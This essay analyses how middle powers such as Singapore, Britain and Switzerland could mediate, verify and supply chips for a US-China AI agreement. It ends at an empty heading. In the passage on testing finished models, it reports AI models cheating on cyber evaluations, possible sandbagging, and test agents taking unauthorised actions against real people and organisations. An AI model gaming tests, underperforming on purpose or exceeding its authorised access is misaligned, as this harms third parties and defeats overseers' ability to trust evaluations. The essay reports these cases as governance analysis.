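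For AI diplomacy, this theory suggests that a close American ally would be most useful in Washington. If British officials said that Beijing would abandon talks over a particular inspection clause, American officials would have some reason to believe them. Chinese officials would have much less reason to believe the British about American red lines, and would put more trust in a country close to Beijing. Two go-betweens, one close to each side, might therefore do better than a single neutral one.

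Such countries are hard to find because a mediator has to be close to the side it is advising but also know something about the other side, and Kydd points out that these qualities tend to conflict. Haig knew what Britain would do because he had spent years with British officials, but those years also made him useless to Argentina. Britain has the opposite problem with AI. It is close to Washington, but it would need better information about Chinese intentions than the Americans already have.

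Mediators may also be more credible if they are democracies. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deceiving the parties is riskier for democracies, because a free press is more likely to expose them. If so, a neutral democracy such as Switzerland could be credible without taking sides. This would help Norway or Britain more than Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, where the press is less free.

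Kydd also acknowledges that his argument covers only one thing mediators do, which is telling one side how determined the other is. A neutral country can still host talks or draft text well, because neither job requires anyone to believe its forecasts.

### Vouching that the other side will comply

Kydd (2006) examined a different problem, in which two parties may both want to cooperate but hold back because each fears that the other will cheat. A mediator can help by vouching for one to the other. This time a mediator firmly on one side fails, and one who cares only about cooperation fails again. In a single encounter, a credible mediator must care about the issue itself, want an outcome between what the two parties want, and not stand to lose too much from conflict.

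These conditions make sense if one imagines a country assuring Washington that Beijing will keep its promise not to train models above an agreed limit. A mediator desperate for a deal would give this assurance even if it expected Beijing to cheat, and a close partner of Beijing might do the same. Washington would believe a close partner of its own, but the mediator also has to reassure Beijing, which would doubt that partner's assurances about the Americans. A country between the two that would be hurt by cheating on either side has a reason to be honest with both.

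The 2003 advice to use a biased mediator holds for bargaining over terms, but not for persuading the parties that both will comply. An AI agreement would need help with both. The parties would have to settle doubts about China's determination, such as whether it would walk out over inspections, and about trust, such as whether it would train a banned model after signing. Trust is probably the harder problem for AI, because the limits would apply to work done inside private data centres.

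The 2006 condition that a mediator have a stake in honest compliance is easier to meet in AI than in a border dispute. A third country may not care who owns a distant island, but it would suffer if a rogue training run produced a system that nobody could control. Another condition, that the mediator not fear conflict too much, is harder to meet for the countries that most often volunteer. Singapore depends on trade with both powers and would lose heavily from a rupture between them, which gives it a reason to vouch for them too readily.

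Kydd adds that a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference. Countries that often mediate have such a reputation to protect, and a lie about AI would make others trust them less in the next dispute. This incentive to be honest is weaker for a government that mediates only at a single summit.

### Technological swing states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some middle powers gain influence by keeping both the United States and China uncertain about what they will do. It calls them technological swing states, meaning countries that have real technical and political capacity and no firm allegiance, but cannot impose rules on the whole system.

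Tran starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their outputs, even with complete access to them. Governments therefore cannot base trust on inspecting the model alone. They turn to procedures such as certification, outside audits and incident reports, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without always knowing why a drug works. Tran argues that this gives influence to whoever runs credible procedures. Since the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI, a capable country with ties to both could certify, translate and mediate.

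Tran illustrates this with three countries. South Korea delays and hedges. It sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 while remaining an American ally, and it obtained US waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different powers on different issues and publishing governance frameworks that fit several legal systems. India tries to redefine the subject, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit, when it shifted attention from precaution towards development and inclusion.

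The evidence is weakest for South Korea. Its waivers helped two Korean companies but did nothing to bring Washington and Beijing together. They also depended on American goodwill, and Tran acknowledges that the Trump administration was signalling by mid-2025 that it might withdraw them. Tran also credits Seoul with securing favoured status under the AI Diffusion Framework, an American scheme for rationing chip exports. But the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the framework, just before companies had to comply. South Korea has limited power over Washington when its gains depend on rules that Washington can cancel within months.

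Singapore has had an AI governance framework since 2019, industry groups have used it as a template, and a large share of South-East Asia's data traffic passes through the city. But Tran gives no example of the American or Chinese government changing its policy because Singapore had certified something. The big data centres that supposedly give Singapore leverage belong to the American companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

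India has the best claim to the role of mediator. Tran expected its 2026 summit to extend its influence as a broker, and both the United States and China endorsed the Delhi declaration. But the declaration was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, so their endorsement is only weak evidence that India could broker limits on dangerous systems.

Tran is careful about how much this proves. The paper uses ideas from network theory as a guide to thinking and does not measure anyone's position in a network. Tran does not offer a complete causal theory or claim that the three governments planned what they did. Because the paper covers only three cases, all chosen to illustrate influence, it cannot show how often hedging countries fail.

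Tran's account also fits badly with Kydd's. Hedging may be a sensible way to survive between two great powers, but it prepares a country poorly to mediate between them. In Kydd's models, a mediator is credible because the parties know what it wants. Milošević, for example, could believe Russia because he knew which side it was on. A swing state profits by hiding its preferences, which gives the parties less reason to believe its reports. Kydd also assumes that the mediator prefers an agreement to a failure, whereas Tran suggests that a country such as South Korea becomes more valuable to both powers as their competition intensifies. Such a country has a motive to keep the rivalry going at a tolerable level.

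### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, just after the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, Singapore hosted a conference on AI safety research for more than 100 AI researchers, company staff and officials. Researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and from universities including MIT, Stanford and Tsinghua. Experts from government-backed AI safety bodies in several countries, including the United States, China and Britain, also took part. The organisers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has advised the Chinese government on AI.

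The result, published that May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is a list of research problems in three groups:

- *Assessment.* How to measure what a system can do and how dangerous it is, including how to test for harmful abilities before release.
- *Development.* How to specify what a system should do and then build one that does it reliably.
- *Control.* How to monitor a system after release, step in when it misbehaves and keep it from escaping human control.

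The groups follow the principle of defence in depth, so if one layer of protection fails, another may still hold. The participants also identified work that competitors would have reason to share, such as evaluation methods and ways to verify claims about AI systems.

Of the things mediators supply, Singapore provided a venue and helped produce a text. It did not need anyone to believe its account of Chinese or American intentions. The subject also helped, because it is much easier to agree that a problem deserves research than to agree to stop a training run, and a company that publishes a better test for deceptive behaviour gives away little of its lead. The participants spoke for themselves and made no commitments on behalf of any government.

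A shared research agenda could still help later negotiations. Negotiators who want to cap dangerous capabilities will need to agree on how to measure them, which would be easier if American and Chinese specialists already used the same terms. Nobody yet knows whether the meeting changed which projects either country funded, so the Consensus is best seen as preparation for diplomacy.

### Britain's plan for the G20

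The British government has chosen a more ambitious task. On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that Britain could act as an "honest broker" on AI because of its expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Haig used the same phrase for his own role in 1982, and thought an honest broker had to be neutral above all.

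The G20 brings together most of the world's largest economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for the Manchester Compact, the text that Burnham wants its members to agree in 2027:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
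3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could accept the first and last of these as they stand. The third would burden companies and governments the most, because outside experts would need access to models and perhaps to unpublished research. None of the four includes a threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

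Burnham announced the principles to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. In a letter dated the day before, the directors of the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, had warned him about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained highly uncertain.

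*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures behind the warning. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. The directors also said no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

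The letter faces Kydd's credibility problem, because a government that wanted an agreement above all else would publish a warning like this whether or not it was true. Britain also wants investment from AI companies, though, and a warning tends to carry more weight when it goes against the speaker's other interests. American officials can also check the figures with the companies. But the letter's main evidence concerns American developers, so it gives Washington little new information about what China is doing or would accept.

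### The American request to the G20

The plan's largest obstacle is the position of the United States, which chairs the G20 in 2026. At the start of September, a White House official said that Washington would press other members not to create new bodies to govern AI. The occasion was a two-day meeting in North Carolina, hosted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk joined by video. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, describes the American argument as procedural: Washington was asking others not to set up institutions that could write rules, and was not proposing any of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety.

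The Manchester Compact could be compatible with this request, at least on paper, because none of its four principles requires a new international body. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Britain's first aim in the G20 is consensus on technical standards for advanced AI, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Existing institutes could apply such standards. The Call for Control, by contrast, asked governments to explore a new institution, which is what Washington opposes most directly.

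The American objection may extend beyond institutions to the premise that AI poses an existential danger. President Trump has called warnings of such danger a "HOAX", though Burnham says he has acknowledged some of the risks. An administration that doubts the danger has little reason to accept outside checks on its leading companies, whoever carries them out.

Enikos reports that Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 crash, when Britain last chaired the G20 and Brown rallied rich countries behind tighter financial regulation. Burnham's job is much harder. In 2009 the United States was in the middle of the crisis and wanted coordinated action, and Brown's London summit that April set up the Financial Stability Board. Washington is now asking the G20 not to create that sort of institution for AI. The board is already dealing with part of the problem, however. In September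 2026 its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that a crisis could bring about global coordination on AI and that governments should prepare for one. On that view, Britain's most useful contribution might be a set of standards that governments could adopt quickly after a serious accident, even if Washington rejects them in 2027. Waiting for a crisis is risky, since the first one might be too large to recover from, but drafting the standards in advance takes little effort.

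Britain's plan needs the support of both the United States and China, as Krasodomski points out. The G20 has an advantage over a club of like-minded countries because both powers are members, but it works by consensus, so either can block or dilute a text. In November 2025 most members adopted a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. An AI compact adopted without the United States would be a coalition statement, and Britain would have failed as a mediator.

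The plan has two other weaknesses. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Britain will therefore ask others to accept independent checks that it has not yet written into its own law. The timetable is also slow. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait that long.

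### What direct talks leave for a mediator

While Britain was preparing its plan, the United States and China began to deal with each other directly on AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

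These talks leave little need for a messenger or a neutral meeting place, just as Pakistan's role shrank after Kissinger reached Beijing. They also weaken Burnham's claim that Britain is uniquely placed to lead, because if the two leaders can settle a point themselves, they have no reason to wait for a G20 presidency.

A middle power could still help by drafting wording for the two governments. After the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Nobody can check compliance with an agreement that exists only in two governments' differing accounts. China's phrase about human control is close to the first principle of the Manchester Compact, so British officials could offer wording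 that both governments have already partly accepted. Washington might not sign it in a multilateral forum, since it may prefer to settle AI issues with Beijing alone.

A mediator could also help if the bilateral talks stall over a trade dispute or Taiwan. Specialists who already meet in Singapore can keep meeting when officials stop, though they have no authority to settle anything.

Trust is the hardest problem for the United States and China to solve between themselves. A channel for discussing incidents lets an American official ask whether a Chinese laboratory has lost control of a model, but gives the official no reason to believe the answer. A third country could help only if it had its own information. Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, but those tests reveal nothing about what a company is training in private. To vouch for either side, a mediator would need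 access to data centres and unreleased models, which both governments would have to grant.

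## Supplying inspectors, test laboratories and neutral sites for verification

Inspectors from a country that both the United States and China admitted would need to check where the advanced chips are, what they are computing, and what the finished models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem in much the same way. Verifying a cap on training runs depends on the first two checks, while verifying a rule against releasing dangerous models depends mainly on the third.

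Rivals can check each other without outside help. Under the START nuclear treaties, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's sites. The first treaty also let each side keep inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). A third country is therefore worth involving in AI verification only if it can provide something that American and Chinese inspectors cannot.

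Much of the technology is also unfinished. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

### Declarations and site inspections

In the simplest method, each government uses company records to declare its large data centres and the chips in them, which gives other governments a baseline to test. The method fails if a government leaves something out. A third country can help detect omissions by comparing the declaration with its own customs records, if the chips passed through its ports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports far above what a country's declared data centres would need.

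Inspectors can then test the declaration by visiting a data centre, counting the chips and leaving cameras to record any removals. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. A visit produces a reliable count for one building on one day, but inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. A host with enough warning could also move chips out beforehand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they need many people and cannot run continuously.

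Inspectors could do some checks by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the tour of a data centre. The method is meant for enforcing American export rules, but using it for that purpose would also test it for a later AI agreement. Even a small country could afford to run such checks, though seeing a rack on video provides weaker evidence than opening it in person.

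A third country's main contribution to site visits is inspectors whom the host fears less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War, and how the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying instead. Chinese officials would probably be just as unhappy about American engineers inspecting a data centre that holds unreleased models. A Brazilian or Swiss inspector could also pass on secrets, but would have a less obvious motive to do so.

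Other countries may also find an outsider's report easier to believe. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, contradicting the American government's claims. The inspectors were right, but the United States invaded anyway.

### The chance of catching a breach

Suppose a country declares 50 data centres, 2 of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that both are among the 40 sites the inspectors don't visit is 40/50 × 39/49, or about 64 per cent, so they catch at least one about 36 per cent of the time. If they draw a new set of 10 on four separate occasions, the chance of missing both every time is 0.637⁴, or about 16 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one rises to about 84 per cent.

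| Sites visited per round | Chance of a catch in one round | Chance after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 57% |
| 10 | 36% | 84% |
| 20 | 64% | 98% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every breach at the sites they visit. If they recognise only half, 10 visits do no better than 5 perfect ones, with a 19 per cent chance of detection in one round and 57 per cent after four. An inspectorate therefore gains as much from doubling the share of breaches its inspectors recognise as from doubling the number of inspectors. Middle powers could help with both by lending and training inspectors.

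Repeated rounds of inspection help only if the breach lasts. If inspectors come once a quarter and a forbidden training run takes three months, they get about one chance to catch it, so the relevant chance of detection is 36 per cent. Whether that is enough to deter a government depends on the penalty. Real inspectors could improve their odds by concentrating on the largest and most suspicious sites, while still choosing some at random so that no site can count on being skipped.

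None of this helps with undeclared sites. If the two forbidden runs take place in undeclared 51st and 52nd data centres, the inspectors have no chance of catching them, however many rounds they carry out.

### Finding undeclared data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes hidden data centres as the problem most likely to defeat an agreement based on controlling chips. It measures their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually spot it because it has so much cooling equipment for such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

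The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would take roughly 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, assuming that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of that. This would give spies and informers some time to notice. But some proposals set much lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses 16 H100s as its threshold for monitoring, about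 600 times fewer than satellites can reliably detect.

American and Chinese intelligence agencies would do most of the searching, since they have better satellites and more spies than any middle power. In earlier cases, though, people with inside knowledge provided the decisive information. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

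In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that governments could introduce right away. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A neutral country could offer whistleblowers a safe place to report. For example, a Chinese engineer who would never contact American intelligence might contact an inspectorate in Geneva.

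### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to find out what the chips are doing. Many recent AI chips have security features that could produce a signed record of the programs they run, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declaration. In principle, this record is the most precise evidence available, but it is unreliable if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and forges it, or if the manufacturer has built a hidden function into the chip.

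The two governments would struggle to trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its products, so Beijing is unlikely to welcome new monitoring functions in them. Washington would have similar doubts about records from Huawei's chips.

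A separate recording device would be easier to trust because it could be much simpler. Factories using older technology could make it while both sides watched, and Germany, Japan and Singapore have such factories. The device is one of the few pieces of verification hardware that a middle power could supply without being able to make advanced chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world and take a fingerprint of all traffic in and out. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the data. The data centre's owner would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask the owner to show that the work it declared matches the recorded traffic.

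Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and add up the computing time it needed. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours. If the owner can account for 20.6 million, a million are unexplained. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, roughly a seventieth of the Californian threshold. The owner could not have hidden a frontier training run in those hours, but could have broken a much stricter limit.

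This analysis fails if the owner has a second cable that nobody found, or writes code that looks innocent when inspectors rerun part of it. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both chip records and external devices until researchers have made much more progress.

### A neutral data centre

To rerun a company's work, inspectors need its code and data, and neither Washington nor Beijing would hand these to the other. Harack and colleagues propose doing the work in a neutral data centre in a third country. It would work like this:

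1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces fingerprints of the work as it happens, and both sides receive them.
2. Later, the developer sends the encrypted work to the neutral site, where computers check it against the fingerprints.
3. The other side supplies its own tests, also encrypted. Some may contain secrets, such as knowledge of biological weapons, and a developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them.
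4. The computers run the tests, send both sides the results and delete the data.

At a neutral site, each side would inspect the building and equipment, and neither could bring anything in or out without the other's agreement. The host country would not see the data. Harack and colleagues expect the host to gain little diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries had such sites and none could threaten to shut down the whole system.

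Human assessors could step in when software gave an unclear answer, but unlike software, they can't be made to forget what they saw. One suggestion is to let them report only "yes" or "no" on each question, then bar them from working for any government or major AI company for several years. Those terms would make it difficult to recruit good people.

Some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and neutrality alone does not keep spies out. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. The Chinese government would want to check a data centre in Switzerland about as carefully as one in the United States.

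### The Group of Scientific Experts

Middle powers can prepare to verify an agreement before one is reached. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to create a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect underground nuclear tests. Its members included American and Soviet specialists. Explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the ground, and recordings from many places make it easier to locate them and tell them apart.

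The group's mandate excluded the political question of whether a monitoring system would be good enough for a treaty. It designed a system in which each station would send a short summary of every signal, and full recordings on request. International data centres would combine these into a list of events, but governments would decide for themselves which events looked like explosions. More than 30 countries tested the system in 1984, with data centres in Stockholm, Washington and Moscow. Larger trials followed in 1991 and 1995.

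The work continued even after the United States declined to resume test ban talks in 1982. When formal negotiations began in 1994, diplomats had a design that scientists had already tested. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring system later detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

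Swedish seismologists had two advantages that AI inspectors lack. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Sweden could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission, whereas a training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia produces no signal that a laboratory in Stockholm can pick up. Earthquakes also gave the seismologists constant practice and a peaceful reason to build stations.

But middle powers could create the practice themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections of the largest data centres, designed to protect trade secrets. Norway or the United Arab Emirates could offer a data centre on its territory and invite American and Chinese specialists to try hiding a training run there and then finding it. As with the Singapore Consensus, neither the American nor the Chinese government would have to commit to anything first.

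### The inspectorates in Vienna and The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is in some respects a better model for an AI inspectorate than the IAEA, which most proposals use.

| | IAEA, Vienna | OPCW, The Hague |
|---|---|---|
| Started work | 1957 | 1997 |
| Members | 178 in 2024 | 193 |
| Governing body | 35 states, 13 of them with advanced nuclear technology | 41 elected states |
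| Duties of the great powers | Accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they offer | Same as for other members |
| Suspected hidden site | The agency can ask for a special inspection | Any member can demand a challenge inspection at short notice |
| Serious breach | The board can report it to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend the state's rights and refer the case to the UN |

The IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them. An AI inspectorate would instead have to inspect the two countries most advanced in AI. The OPCW is a closer precedent, because the United States and Russia had to let its inspectors watch them destroy the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons.

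No member state requested a challenge inspection, the OPCW's strongest power, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a request in return or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Host governments also keep some control over who inspects them. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as the rules allowed.

The most useful part of the OPCW's system for middle powers is probably its network of laboratories. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories in at least two countries, chosen from a list of laboratories that have passed regular tests. The list includes Spiez in Switzerland and a university institute in Helsinki. The OPCW can also add samples whose contents it already knows, so it is likely to catch a laboratory that makes mistakes or invents results. An AI inspectorate could similarly give two institutes the same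 AI model, along with a control model whose abilities it already knew.

The United States might refuse to let its companies' models leave the country. Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention banned inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. It also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

### Testing finished models

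Evaluators give a model tasks to see what it can do. They need access to the model, good tests and enough computing power, and they report on its abilities under those conditions. Governments outside the United States and China already do this work. The best known of their testers is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

AISI gets its access through voluntary arrangements. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added Microsoft in May 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to the commentator tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

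AISI's latest major result came on 1 December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network that its designers had tried to secure, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into any real company. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done, so a foreign government without the cooperation of AI companies would have learned much less.

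These tests can go wrong in several ways. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A model might also perform badly on purpose (sandbagging), or do much better with more computing power. And a company could submit one model for testing and use another.

Hosting the tests carries its own risks. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs the AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since changed its security. A country that wants to host an international test laboratory would need to be able to contain models that their developers have failed to contain.

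Other countries' institutes cooperate through a network founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and the network published a best-practice guide for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026).

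The network writes common methods for testing models but has no power to demand access to them. China is not a member. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said in a February 2026 statement that it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". The network's members could supply an inspectorate with trained people and tested methods, but China would have little reason to accept the network itself as a neutral judge.

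In July 2026 Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading American models in cyber ability. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model that month, so foreign governments did not need special access to study it. The joint finding may be accurate, but Chinese officials would trust it more if Singapore or Brazil had taken part in the testing.

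### Consent and security clearance

The main weakness of all these testers is that they depend on other people's permission. A developer can refuse to share a model, or offer only "black box" access, which lets evaluators question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says most evaluators today get only black box access. Governments can be just as protective of their companies. The United States rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons partly because it feared the plan would expose commercial secrets.

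Technology may make it less risky to give inspectors access. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown how organisations can jointly approve code and run it on each other's private data without revealing that data. Harack thinks companies and institutes could use this method widely now, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

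Developers may also want outside checks, since a company that accepts costly safety rules has an interest in knowing that its rivals do too. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments. But a company can change its mind when a test threatens a profitable release, so laws that make access for outside testers a condition of selling a model would be more reliable.

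Security clearance is a harder problem, because tests of whether a model can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons may rely on classified knowledge that governments share with few others. Britain, Canada and Australia are best placed to receive American secrets because they already belong to an intelligence alliance with the United States, but that closeness makes them less acceptable to China. Switzerland and Singapore are more acceptable to China but less well placed to receive those secrets. An inspectorate could divide the work, with American allies helping to design the secret tests and a neutral country running them in a sealed data centre, but this depends on the security technology that Harack does not yet trust.

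In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in the English town of Banbury where staff with British security clearance could examine the source code of its telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the centre, and British intelligence officials helped oversee it. The centre found serious flaws, but for years it could not confirm that the code it had studied was the code running in Britain's networks. AI testers face the same difficulty when they try to show that the model they tested is the one a company uses. In July 2020, two months after new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, the British government ordered Huawei's equipment out of the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

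## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre, but a country that makes something AI chips depend on can refuse to sell it without anyone's permission. The Astralis Foundation says many middle powers "hold real cards" here. The strongest source of leverage is a chipmaking machine that only the Netherlands can build. The Dutch government already limits who may buy it, but largely because the United States asked it to, so it isn't clear that the Netherlands could restrict sales on its own.

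### How companies make an AI chip

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, but factories in East Asia make nearly all of them. A factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times to build the circuit in layers.

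Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which ASML makes in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon make in Japan, use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML sells them, which gives the Netherlands what Chatham House calls a "geopolitical bargaining chip".

ASML depends on suppliers of its own. A laser from the German company Trumpf hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and each droplet becomes a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Lenses would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors that only Zeiss, another German company, can make. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, California.

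An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best processors, mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes almost all of the insulating film in that base.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
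| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others (Japan) | about 90% |
| Machines that apply photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about 90% |
| Contract chip-making | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70.4% (fourth quarter of 2025) |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33% (second quarter of 2026) |

The Japanese shares are rough industry estimates. The TSMC figure comes from Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). It covers all contract chipmaking, including chips for cars and washing machines, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chips. Samsung came second with 7.1 per cent, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had about 5 per cent. The HBM shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported by SamMobile (2026). The American company Micron makes most of the remaining HBM.

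### Weaponized interdependence

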